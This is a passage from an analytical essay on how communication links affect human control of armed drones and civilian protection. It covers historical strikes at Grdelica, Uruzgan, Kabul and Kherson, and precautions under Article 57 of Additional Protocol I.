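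Commanders sometimes keep control of a strike even when they could leave it to the aircrew. In *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, Major Brady describes an attack based on a real event in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew had found an enemy convoy, and the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away. Ground controllers hundreds of kilometres away nevertheless directed the strike by satellite radio, using procedures meant for bombing close to friendly soldiers. Brady thinks this misused the procedures. The controllers may have had information that the crew lacked, but in his example the distant approval did nothing to protect friendly troops.

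In December 2016, during the same campaign's battle for Mosul, the coalition's American commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, issued a directive that let more advisers near the front call in air strikes without going through a strike cell in Baghdad. A coalition spokesman, Colonel John Dorrian, confirmed the change to the Associated Press in February 2017.

Townsend's directive shortened the chain of people who had to approve strikes, a change that didn't depend on the data rate of their links. There seem to be no public figures for how much faster the strikes became. Civilian deaths rose in the following months, but the fighting had also moved into the crowded west of the city, so the timing alone doesn't show that delegation caused the increase.

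An adviser closer to the fighting may understand a street better than an officer in Baghdad and need fewer images of it. But the adviser may also be under fire, or working beside soldiers who are, which makes it harder to refuse a request for a strike. Townsend still left the decision with a person. If a commander leaves the decision to the weapon, it can strike without waiting for an answer, but no person looks at the target first.

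### Approval in advance and command by intent

The rocket truck example shows why Amoroso and Tamburrini find the "wider loop" of decisions before launch largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. Before takeoff, a planner can approve attacks on "rocket trucks in this valley" but can't know that one of them will stop beside a school at 4.10 p.m. During the mission, a person or a machine still has to decide which objects fit that description and whether attacking each one would be lawful.

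They propose instead to vary the required human control with the situation. By default, a person would choose the target, if necessary from several that software suggests. For dynamic targeting in what they call structured scenarios, software could select the target for a person to approve, provided the person confirms that no civilians are present. A human veto would be enough only for systems such as those that defend bases and vehicles against incoming rockets. Weapons that select and attack targets with no further human involvement would be unacceptable. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering or flying in a swarm, would require tighter control.

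These rules require the most data where links are worst. Choosing among three targets requires pictures of each, and confirming that a place is empty of civilians requires a wider view than recognising a truck. The rules may also be too strict for the Brimstone salvo at Sebha. If the crews chose the group of vehicles and the missiles then chose among them, Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably have to reject the attack, even though few targets on land could be easier to tell from civilians.

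Hepworth and colleagues propose a form of "meaningful human command" in which the commander sets the mission's purpose, the acceptable risk and the limits, and the machine works out the rest. They want machines to be able to adapt to situations that nobody listed, whereas Devitt, who introduced the term, wanted a directive that settles the permitted actions in advance.

There is a good case for telling a drone the purpose of its mission when the communication link is weak. The purpose has to be sent only once, possibly before the mission begins, and it can remain useful after a detailed plan has failed. For example, a drone given the purpose of stopping rockets from hitting a town could ignore an empty launcher and look for a loaded one, while a drone given only a description of the launcher might waste its warhead on the empty one.

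In a fictional example, a ground robot carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The robot asks for guidance, finds that its message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

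Most people would want an ambulance driver to do the same. But because the link failed, the robot has exceeded a limit its commander set. If an armed drone with orders to stay 300 metres from buildings found a rocket truck 280 metres from one, the same reasoning might lead it to attack. The commander could approve the attack afterwards but could not undo it. Under the 2023 American directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits has to stop or obtain further input from an operator, so the drone could not take the lack of a reply as permission.

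Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines may not correctly interpret a commander's intent in every setting. They class the application of commander's intent to machines as "Yes and No", and warn that misinterpretation is more likely in a complex environment. The robot in their example never has to decide whether somebody is a civilian, which is the hardest problem. The example therefore supports trusting a robot to find a route much more strongly than it supports trusting one to find a target.

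A commander could use intent more cautiously by letting a drone depart from its orders only to use less force. The drone could choose another route, wait, or call off an attack that no longer served the mission, but it would need a person's approval to widen the area or add a type of target. This would keep some of the flexibility that Hepworth and colleagues want, and the instructions could still be sent over a very weak link. However, the rocket truck at 280 metres would escape, putting the people it fires at next at risk.

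## Whether a better link protects civilians

A force that keeps close control of its robots lets some targets escape and expects to kill fewer civilians in return. This only works if the robot's images show the civilians in time, and somebody recognises them and stops the attack. A better link improves the images and delivers the command to stop faster. But in some of the best-documented attacks on civilians, the operators had a working image feed and the attack still went ahead.

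| Attack | What the operators could see | Time in which to react | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grdelica, 1999, first bomb | A narrow view of a bridge on a small screen | Less than 1 second according to NATO, up to 7 or 8 according to a critic | The train came into view too late |
| Grdelica, second bomb | Smoke and cloud over the same bridge | Long enough to fly round again | The crew attacked without a clear view |
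| Uruzgan, 2010 | Drone video, with two children visible before the attack | Hours | The drone crew played down signs of civilians |
| Kabul, 2021 | Drone video, with a child visible before launch | Eight hours for the car, two minutes for the child | Staff misread the driver's day, and nobody noticed the child |
| Kherson, from 2024 | Live video, mostly in daylight | Until the drone released its explosive | The crews meant to attack civilians |

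### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and the bomb hit a passenger train. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, said the pilot had launched the weapon from many miles away and was guiding it on a five-inch screen. By Clark's account, the pilot was staring at his aim point when the train appeared, less than a second before impact. A committee advising prosecutors at the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) put the deaths at at least ten, and Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20.

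Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical report, argued that NATO's video misrepresented the speed of events and that the crew had much longer to react. The committee replied that even by his figures the crew probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds. Under the assumptions used earlier for a large bomb, receiving the picture, reacting to it and sending a command would have taken five and a half seconds. In the remaining two seconds, the bomb could have shifted its point of impact by about 10 metres, on a bridge about 50 metres long.

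To divert such a bomb in time, the crew would have had to see the train 21 seconds before impact. At 80 kilometres an hour, the train was nearly half a kilometre away at that point, far outside a picture zoomed in on the bridge. A higher data rate could have given the crew a wider view in the same detail, but someone would also have had to watch the edges of the picture. A view along the track from a second aircraft, or a railway timetable, might have warned the crew just as well.

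The second bomb is harder to excuse. The crew knew they had hit a train, but they flew round again and aimed at the other end of the bridge. By the time the bomb arrived, smoke and cloud had covered that end and the train had slid forward, so the bomb hit it too. No control link can show what smoke hides from the camera, but the crew could have held back because they couldn't see. The committee's members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but all advised against a criminal investigation.

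### Hours of video in Uruzgan and Kabul

In February 2010, American special forces near the village of Khod in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan, took three approaching vehicles for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. The crew of a Predator drone tracked the vehicles from Nevada for more than three hours before helicopters destroyed them. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

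Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's inquiry, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Gisick (2010), citing a summary of the inquiry, reports that two children were visible among the vehicles before the attack. McHale called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed command posts responsible for analysing the crew's reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the posts failed to give the ground commander accurate analysis or options.

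The link between the drone and Nevada therefore worked. The errors arose afterwards, as information passed from the people watching the video to the officer who had to decide. Sending him the video as well might have helped, but he already expected an attack, and he would have had to interpret small figures on a screen during an operation.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American strike cell looking for a bomber followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for eight hours as he drove around. A drone then fired a missile at his car in a family compound and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

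A child was visible in the compound two minutes before launch. According to CBS News, Said told reporters that the people watching "100% did not pick up on the child". Two minutes was ample time to cancel the launch, and even CODE's link would have carried 60 snapshots in that time.

Said's team found the child in the same data the strike cell had used. He acknowledged, in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, that he had weeks to study it while the strike cell had hours. His reviewers also knew that children had died there, so they knew what to look for. Their success is good evidence that the picture was clear enough to reveal the child, but it doesn't show that an ordinary viewer would have spotted the child at the time.

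Long surveillance can even make a mistake worse, because more video, however clear, gives a crew more events to misread. Suppose a crew initially thinks a driver is equally likely to be a bomber or an aid worker. They see him load his car with containers that could hold explosives or water. If bombers and aid workers do this equally often, it doesn't help the crew tell which he is. But if the crew wrongly assumes that bombers do it twice as often, five such events raise their odds that he is a bomber from even to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent.

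Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, such as having someone in the cell argue against the target. He also warned several times against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme. The Uruzgan case gives that argument some support, because the people involved also expected an enemy and interpreted hours of video to fit that expectation. But two disasters can't establish how often this happens, and the Pentagon classified Said's full report.

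### Drone attacks on civilians in Kherson

Russian drone crews around Kherson have had about as much control over their drones as a communication link allows. They fly them short distances across the Dnipro river, see their targets live and decide for themselves when to attack. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concludes that the crews have used this control to hunt civilians since July 2024, in the city and in 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river.

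Most of the drones were commercial models the crews had adapted to drop explosives. The investigators examined more than 300 videos, established where 124 had been filmed, and interviewed 91 people, including victims who appeared in the footage. In the incidents they investigated, they found no soldiers or military equipment at the scene. One woman was walking her dog in January 2025 when she saw two drones coming and tried to hide under a bush. The drones dropped explosives on either side of her, and she survived with a concussion and shrapnel wounds. Ukrainian prosecutors attribute 146 deaths and 1,405 injuries to drone attacks in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

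The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that the attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. By October 2025 it had evidence of similar attacks over an area stretching more than 300 kilometres, according to its *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that the findings of crimes against humanity concern short-range drones, not long-range ones. The difference is whether intent was proven, and it does not mean that long-range drones, many of which fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, kill fewer civilians.

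The evidence of intent is strong because the investigators could compare what the pilot saw with what the victims described. It can't show what share of Russian crews attack civilians, since the people running Telegram channels linked to the units chose which videos to post. The Commission also looked into Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the province, but could not corroborate them because Russia did not cooperate.

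A clear picture helps operators do whatever they intend, including harm civilians. In Kherson, a Ukrainian jammer protects residents by cutting the Russian pilot's video, and a better Russian link would endanger them. The same video later helped investigators prove what the pilots had done, which would have been much harder if software had picked the targets with nobody watching.

The interaction between the link and the people who use it can be reduced to a product:

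share of harm prevented = chance that the picture shows the civilians in time × chance that someone recognises them × chance that someone stops the attack

The percentages below are invented.

| Link and crew | Picture shows them | Someone recognises them | Someone stops | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak link, attentive crew | 40% | 80% | 90% | 29% |
| Good link, attentive crew | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
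| Weak link, crew convinced the target is hostile | 40% | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Good link, crew convinced the target is hostile | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Good link, crew that wants to hit civilians | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The better link more than doubles the protection in both pairs, but it saves 36 people in every 100 when the crew is attentive and only about 4 when the crew has made up its mind. A commander with a fixed budget and a crew that has made up its mind would do better to spend on training.

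### Attacks that stopped

Inquiries begin after people have been killed, so they make human control look worse than it is. If a pilot sees a child and turns away, there is usually nothing to investigate. The Israeli video of a diverted missile and the long use of "shift cold" show that crews call off attacks when they see civilians, though no count of such decisions seems to be public.

Some inquiries into disasters record a partial success. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were present, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The crews had a fresh view and noticed something that had not stopped the attack during hours of surveillance. By then many of the victims were probably dead or dying.

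Two days after the Grdelica strike, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, believing they belonged to Serbian forces who were burning villages. About 70 to 75 people died, most of them refugees, according to the Yugoslav government. In the ICTY committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11.10. Someone voiced doubts about the convoy at about 12.40, and an order at about 13.00 suspended attacks until crews could verify the target.

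The pilots had looked at the convoy with the naked eye from about 5 kilometres up, and NATO said the vehicles appeared to be military from that height. On the cockpit video they looked like tractors. The aircraft therefore already had a useful picture on board, without needing a long-distance link. Afterwards a NATO commander ordered crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones. That rule protects refugees even if the pilot's view is poor, provided he can tell that the convoy is mixed, but it also spares some real military targets.

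### Precautions in Afghanistan

The best evidence that a force can deliberately reduce civilian harm comes from Afghanistan. Between 2007 and mid-2009, air attacks accounted for 60 per cent of the civilian deaths that American forces caused, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010). In most air incidents that harmed civilians, the aircraft were supporting a ground commander. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who had just taken command, directed his forces to use air power more carefully.

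The study compares the first six months of 2009 with the same months of 2010, which avoids mistaking the winter lull in fighting for an improvement. Civilian casualties from air attacks fell by about half, even though troops and operations increased. Casualties from close support by fixed-wing aircraft fell by 73 per cent, and those from helicopters fell by 30 per cent. The helicopter figure includes the Uruzgan attack.

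McChrystal's directive added little to earlier ones. The study's team attributed the difference to his insistence on it. Aircrews began asking the ground commander whether he was sure there were no civilians and whether anyone had seen a child. Some asked for the initials of the person who had identified the target, so that everybody knew who was responsible. These exchanges take a few seconds of radio speech and are useful even without video.

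The team warned that the timing did not prove the directive caused the fall. The directive also did not make the war as a whole safer for civilians. The total number of casualties the coalition caused stayed roughly constant through 2009 and the first half of 2010, because soldiers shot more people at checkpoints and in firefights. But the fall in the air figures is large and began at about the right time, so the directive probably accounts for some of it.

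Larry Lewis, the study's lead analyst, later wrote a report for CNA (2018), an American research organisation, in which he attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A person had made the final decision in these cases, so requiring one to do so would not have prevented the casualties. Lewis recommends making difficult judgements earlier, for example by having analysts study the "pattern of life" in a place until they know what normal civilian activity looks like there. He found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission.

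Studying the pattern of life can take days of video, but the video doesn't have to be live. A drone can record it and bring it home, or send it slowly from somewhere the enemy isn't jamming. Analysts would then need much less from the link during the attack, at least for people who behave as they did on earlier days.

Lewis's figure covers only half of the casualties. Some of the others were presumably near a target that the attackers had identified correctly, and a late look with time to abort could have helped them. His argument is therefore stronger against relying only on the last human decision than against having one. He accepts that human judgement is essential but wants it spread over the whole process.

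### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

An earlier analysis by Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. This suggests that live video and hours of watching are not enough to protect civilians, since drones offer both, while jets pass over a target for only a few minutes.

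The figure is a rate per engagement, so it does not mean that drones harmed more people in total. If 1 per cent of 100 drone strikes and 0.1 per cent of 2,000 crewed strikes caused civilian casualties, one drone strike and two crewed strikes would have done so. Lewis explained in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* that when a strike did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for drones and crewed aircraft.

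The link may not explain why drones had a worse record than crewed aircraft. A drone pilot in Nevada does see compressed video that arrives late, while a crew overhead has its own sensors and can look out of the window. But Galey (2014) reports that Lewis's remedies were better training and intelligence analysis, not a better link. The two kinds of aircraft may also have had different jobs. If commanders sent drones after individuals in villages and jets to help troops in open country, the drones would have had a worse record even with identical links and equally good crews. Drones also tend to stay after a strike, so somebody is more likely to see the casualties and report them.

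Readers outside the Pentagon can't check these explanations because all of the study except its executive summary was still classified when Geographical Imaginations (2013) described it. The finding shows that persistent video doesn't guarantee precision, but it doesn't show how a drone would have performed with a better link.

### Deliberate and dynamic strikes

Planned strikes are generally thought to kill fewer civilians than hurried ones, and the limited evidence supports this. Human Rights Watch concluded that planned air strikes on fixed targets killed few civilians in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States acknowledged 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders. All of them missed their intended targets, and the four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. The organisation also found that in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, few civilian deaths came from planned air strikes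 and most came from rapid strikes in support of troops under fire.

These categories don't match NATO's exactly. Close air support can be planned in advance, and strikes requested by troops under fire may be closer to combat engagement than to dynamic targeting. A more serious problem is that a share of deaths doesn't show the number of deaths per strike. If 90 per cent of all strikes were dynamic, about 90 per cent of harmful strikes would probably be dynamic even if both kinds were equally dangerous.

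RAND, an American research organisation, found that the vast majority of the coalition's air strikes in the 2017 battle of Raqqa were dynamic and left little time to reduce the risk to civilians, according to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*. The account does not give separate figures for the harm caused by deliberate and dynamic strikes. Military Times (2022) reports that the coalition had also encircled the city, trapping civilians, and that its reliance on air power made it hard to learn where they were sheltering. A better link would not let a drone see people in a cellar.

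Even a proper rate could mislead. In the invented example below, 1 per cent of strikes in open country and 10 per cent of strikes in towns harm civilians, whether the strikes are deliberate or dynamic.

| Type of strike | In open country | In towns | Strikes that harm civilians | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deliberate | 800 | 200 | 8 + 20 = 28 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 dynamic | 200 | 800 | 2 + 80 = 82 | 8.2% |

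Dynamic strikes look three times as dangerous only because more of them take place in towns. Real dynamic strikes also differ in urgency, type of target, available weapon and whether friendly troops are about to be killed. Some have an excellent link, such as a soldier with a radio who can see the target.

Planning does not guarantee safety either. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, compares the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a 1994 accident over Iraq during Operation Provide Comfort. The embassy was a fixed target that staff had examined in advance, but the attack lacked a live view. In the accident over Iraq, American fighter pilots had a live view of two American helicopters, which were moving and unexpected, but mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people.

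### Isolating the effect of the link

Any comparison also depends on counting the victims, which armed forces do badly from the air. For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian casualties, while Airwars, a British monitoring group, estimated between 490 and 1,118. For Afghanistan in the same year, the Pentagon reported 108, while an outside count was 559. *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022) quotes Michael McNerney of RAND, who considered Airwars' methods "very rigorous" and the military's flawed by comparison.

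McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, explain part of the gap. After a strike on a building, an overhead camera often can't show who was inside. Intelligence staff focus on the enemy, and the military demands more proof of a civilian death than its stated standard requires. Outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. McNerney and colleagues also found that lessons from harmful strikes did not reach all the units that needed them.

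Poor casualty counts could bias a study against better links. A force with good video sees more of the people it has hurt, so it may record more civilian casualties than a force with poor video, even if it causes no more.

None of these studies set out to measure the effect of link quality. The joint study examined a change in orders, Lewis compared types of aircraft, and McNerney and colleagues reviewed how the Pentagon investigates and responds to civilian harm. To isolate the link's effect, researchers would need to record the picture quality, delay and interruptions for each attack, then compare attacks on similar targets in similar places with similar urgency. They would also need records of the attacks that crews called off, because a good link would protect civilians by helping crews see when to call off an attack.

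If a poor link raised the share of attacks that harm civilians from 1 to 2 per cent, a study would need about 2,300 attacks with a poor link and 2,300 with a good one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need many more if investigators missed most of the casualties.

The speed limits on Starlink are close to a natural experiment because they slowed Ukrainian links suddenly and for reasons unrelated to any particular target. Researchers with access to the units' records could compare attacks and aborts before and after the limits began. But the units cancelled some missions, perhaps those in which the pilot most needed to see, so the remaining flights may already have been safer for civilians.

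## How lawyers weigh a limited link

International humanitarian law requires attackers to check their targets, choose weapons with civilians in mind and stop if they turn out to be wrong. It has no rule about control links, but a weak link can make each of these duties harder to meet. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires "constant care" to spare civilians and lists particular duties.

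| Duty in Article 57 | What a link can add | What an attacker can do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Recent pictures of the target | Use scouts, satellites and earlier surveillance |
| Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians | A weapon that somebody can steer or divert | Use a smaller warhead or attack at a quieter hour |
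| Refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | A view of who is nearby now | Estimate who is usually there at that hour |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or the harm would be excessive | The picture that reveals the problem, and the abort command | Rely on software in the weapon |
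| Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it | Very little | Broadcast a warning or drop leaflets |
| Attack the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Very little | Compare the target files |

### What "feasible" means

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I doesn't define "feasible". Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement restricting incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Britain and several other states have declared that they read the word the same way in Additional Protocol I.

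That phrase covers the trade-off between military effect and civilian safety. Suppose a brigade could keep a pilot's video working by sending up a relay drone. The humanitarian consideration is that the pilot might see a family beside the target. The military considerations include the price of the relay, the other mission it could have flown and the chance that its transmissions expose the crew. A commander may consider all of these, and the definition doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The commander would struggle to justify leaving a spare relay unused, but would have a much better case for going without one if soldiers had to carry it up a ridge under shellfire.

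Military considerations can excuse an attacker from taking a precaution, because the law requires only feasible precautions. The bans on attacking civilians and on causing excessive harm have no such qualification. If a commander leaves a communications relay behind and an attack without it would cause excessive harm, the attack is unlawful, however good the reason for leaving the relay.

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China and every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye. Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not joined either. Customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as law, imposes similar basic duties on states outside the treaty. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that the main precautions were customary in wars between states and in civil wars.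 The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but disputes parts of the study.

States outside the treaty can still dispute the details. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye said that accepting the text did not mean it recognised the wording as settled customary law, according to an automatic UN transcript.

### Does losing the link lower the duty?

In her 2025 essay *The Law of Armed Conflict*, Laurie Blank considers an advanced force that has to fight "in the dark", without its usual satellites, video and communications. She concludes that the duty to take precautions stays the same, but the feasible precautions change. When joining Additional Protocol I, Austria declared that commanders base their decisions on the information "actually available" to them, and Britain refers to what is "reasonably available". An attacker with good surveillance may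 therefore have to check things that an attacker without it could not.

A pilot whose video of the parked car fails 2 kilometres away hasn't broken the law merely because he can't look again. He may still be able to ask an observer, compare the car with earlier footage or wait. If he can do none of these, he has done what was feasible, but that alone doesn't entitle him to attack. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The Pentagon added a comparable presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

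Not all uncertainty counts as doubt in this sense. Blank stresses that the legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the available information, and that honest mistakes happen. A blurred picture may be enough if it shows a tank in a column of tanks, but usually not if it shows a car outside a shop.

She expects some armed forces to argue that a lost link should lower the standard itself, and thinks this would sound unconvincing from forces that have advertised their precision for years. She also sees a danger in believing that the law is stricter than it is. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American commanders worked under rules that were often stricter than the law, and many soldiers came to think the law required those rules. If they find in a larger war that they can't follow the rules without constant video, they may conclude that the law itself is unworkable.

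Blank proposes training commanders and their lawyers without the technology, and collecting information about civilian life before the technology fails. This fits Lewis's findings on misidentification in Afghanistan. Blank's argument is strong on what the treaty says, but it gives commanders little guidance about how old a picture may be or how much jamming makes it impracticable to look again.

### Must an attacker who expects jamming choose another weapon or refrain?

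A commander who knows that jamming is likely can't plan as though the pilot will be able to turn away. Take 100 attacks in which civilians would come near the target in 28. Suppose that a pilot with a working link would break off in 20 of those 28 cases, leaving 8 in which civilians are in danger. If the link fails in 60 of the 100 flights, at random, the expected number is:

(0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 28) = 20

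These numbers are invented. The commander has to weigh the higher figure because Article 57 concerns the harm the attacker expects. A commander who counts on an abort command that probably won't arrive will estimate less than half of the expected harm.

The duty to choose suitable weapons doesn't always require using the weapon with the best link. Blank cites American, Canadian, Australian and German military manuals that reject a general duty to use precision weapons. The American manual allows a commander to save them for other attacks. By the same reasoning, a unit with ten fibre-optic drones may keep some for a target in a more crowded area and send a radio drone against a bunker in a field.

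The German manual adds that in some situations an attacker can't meet its obligations without precision weapons. The same must hold for communication links. If a fibre-optic drone is the only available weapon whose pilot could tell a military truck from a farmer's among parked vehicles, the unit has to use it, wait for the truck to drive into open country, or leave the target alone. But if an attack is lawful with the links available, the unit doesn't have to refrain just because a better link that isn't feasible would make it safer.

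One objection is that this rewards jamming, because a defender could park a rocket launcher in a village, switch on a jammer and expect the attacker to hold back. Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields and requires defenders to keep military objectives away from populated areas where feasible. But under the Protocol, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. Because the villagers didn't choose the jammer, the law keeps protecting them even if that puts the attacker at some military disadvantage.

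The military disadvantage is smaller than the objection implies, because jamming alone doesn't make a launcher immune from attack. The attacker can still use another weapon, or strike without a link if the expected harm to civilians wouldn't be excessive. Lawyers weigh that harm against the launcher's military value, which is high if it is firing on a town.

### Does the duty to cancel mean anything when nobody can reach the weapon?

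Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful. On a narrow reading, the duty applies only when somebody learns of the problem and can still act on it. Gunners can't recall a shell, and hardly anyone thinks this makes artillery unlawful.

The problem with this reading is that a force could avoid the duty by not looking. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, but a drone without a link may search for an hour. If a bus arrives in that time, its presence does not become apparent because nobody is watching.

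The most workable answer is to place much of the duty before launch. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that users of an autonomous weapon must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. If a passing bus is foreseeable, the planners need to keep the weapon away from the bus route, equip it to recognise a bus and break off the attack, or not launch it. Recognition software can fail, and the people who choose to rely on it remain responsible for that choice.

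Sometimes headquarters learns of the bus from a soldier at the scene but can't reach the drone. Headquarters doesn't breach the duty to cancel an attack when it has no way to do so, but an investigator should then ask why the force launched a weapon it couldn't stop. A reserved abort channel takes so little data that a force would find it hard to justify leaving one out of a new long-range drone as a military necessity. The channel wouldn't protect people who arrive after the abort deadline, however.

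### Must a state buy or reserve link capacity?

Blank says the law doesn't oblige a state to develop or buy particular technology. An army that can afford only analogue radios may fight with them if it follows the same rules as everyone else. A duty to buy the best equipment would put states that couldn't afford it in breach of the law before they had attacked anyone.

This creates a bad incentive, since a rich state could also buy a cheap link and later claim that nothing better was feasible. The public may hold the state to a higher standard than the law requires. Blank quotes the legal scholar Gabriella Blum's remark that capabilities raise expectations. The remaining legal duties still restrict the state, because with poor links it has to give up more attacks in towns.

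Article 57 seems to govern how a force shares out the communication capacity it already has, even though it doesn't govern the defence budget. Blank accepts, citing other military lawyers, that surveillance to verify one target may not be feasible if another task needs the aircraft more. So a brigade may give capacity to a medical evacuation before a drone attack. But if it gives that capacity to a routine video conference while a pilot attacks a street on the basis of one blurred frame, it can hardly claim that getting a second picture was impracticable.

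A company's control over the link further complicates the legal assessment. When Starlink failed without warning in October 2026, Ukrainian crews could not have planned for it. By November they knew speed limits could return, and their commanders had to account for that risk when choosing a weapon.

### Supervision as a legal requirement

Both sides in this dispute agree that people remain responsible for whether an attack is lawful, but they disagree about whether a person must be able to change the decision after launch.

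The ICRC says existing law requires commanders to ensure that every strike an autonomous weapon could make would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. It thinks commanders can do this only under strict constraints. This demands careful planning, but a weapon without a communication link could in principle meet the requirement.

The ICRC wants a new treaty to go further and prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, time, area and scale, and allow them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also require effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation "or, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization". It is unclear from this wording whether a self-destruct timer could replace supervision as a whole or only deactivation.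 The difference matters a great deal for a drone cut off from its operator by heavy jamming.

Amoroso and Tamburrini go further in one respect, because they would normally have a person choose each target, or at least confirm a planned one.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with humanitarian law better than people do. If he is right, always requiring a live human decision could lead to more civilian deaths, and limits set before launch could satisfy the law once the software is good enough.

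The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul support Heller's description of people but not his forecast about machines. There is almost no public evidence on how often target-recognition software mistakes civilians for fighters in combat. The software also learns what a hostile vehicle looks like from training data, and that data could include a crew's false assumption about water containers.

Some governments defend limits set in advance on simpler grounds. According to the UN transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia took a position that would let a government call almost anything control. It told the preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that human control was important but that states should decide its form, according to the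 transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Existing law better supports setting limits in advance than requiring supervision. Article 57 doesn't mention supervision, and it has to cover shells and cruise missiles as well as drones. The ICRC's proposal for a new treaty suggests that it doesn't consider the present rules clear enough. Current practice provides a good argument for requiring supervision in new law. The ICRC reports that operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use today, apart from mines. But many of these weapons are fixed defences close to their operators, where a cable or short radio link is enough. This requirement would be far harder to meet 200 kilometres inside a contested environment.

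### One weapon and three targets

A hypothetical one-way drone has no link for the last half-hour of its flight. It recognises one type of target from pictures loaded before launch, stays within a set area and crashes on empty ground or water if it finds no match.

The first target is an enemy frigate sailing at 20 knots. In half an hour it can travel 18.5 kilometres in any direction, so the drone may have to search about 1,080 square kilometres of sea. A frigate is military by nature and does not look like a fishing boat, but a hospital ship or a freighter could be in the area, and the frigate's crew might surrender. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea, which is slightly less than all feasible precautions according to the ICRC's 1987 commentary. An attack would probably be lawful if planners knew what other ships were nearby and had confirmed by testing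 that the software could tell the ships apart.

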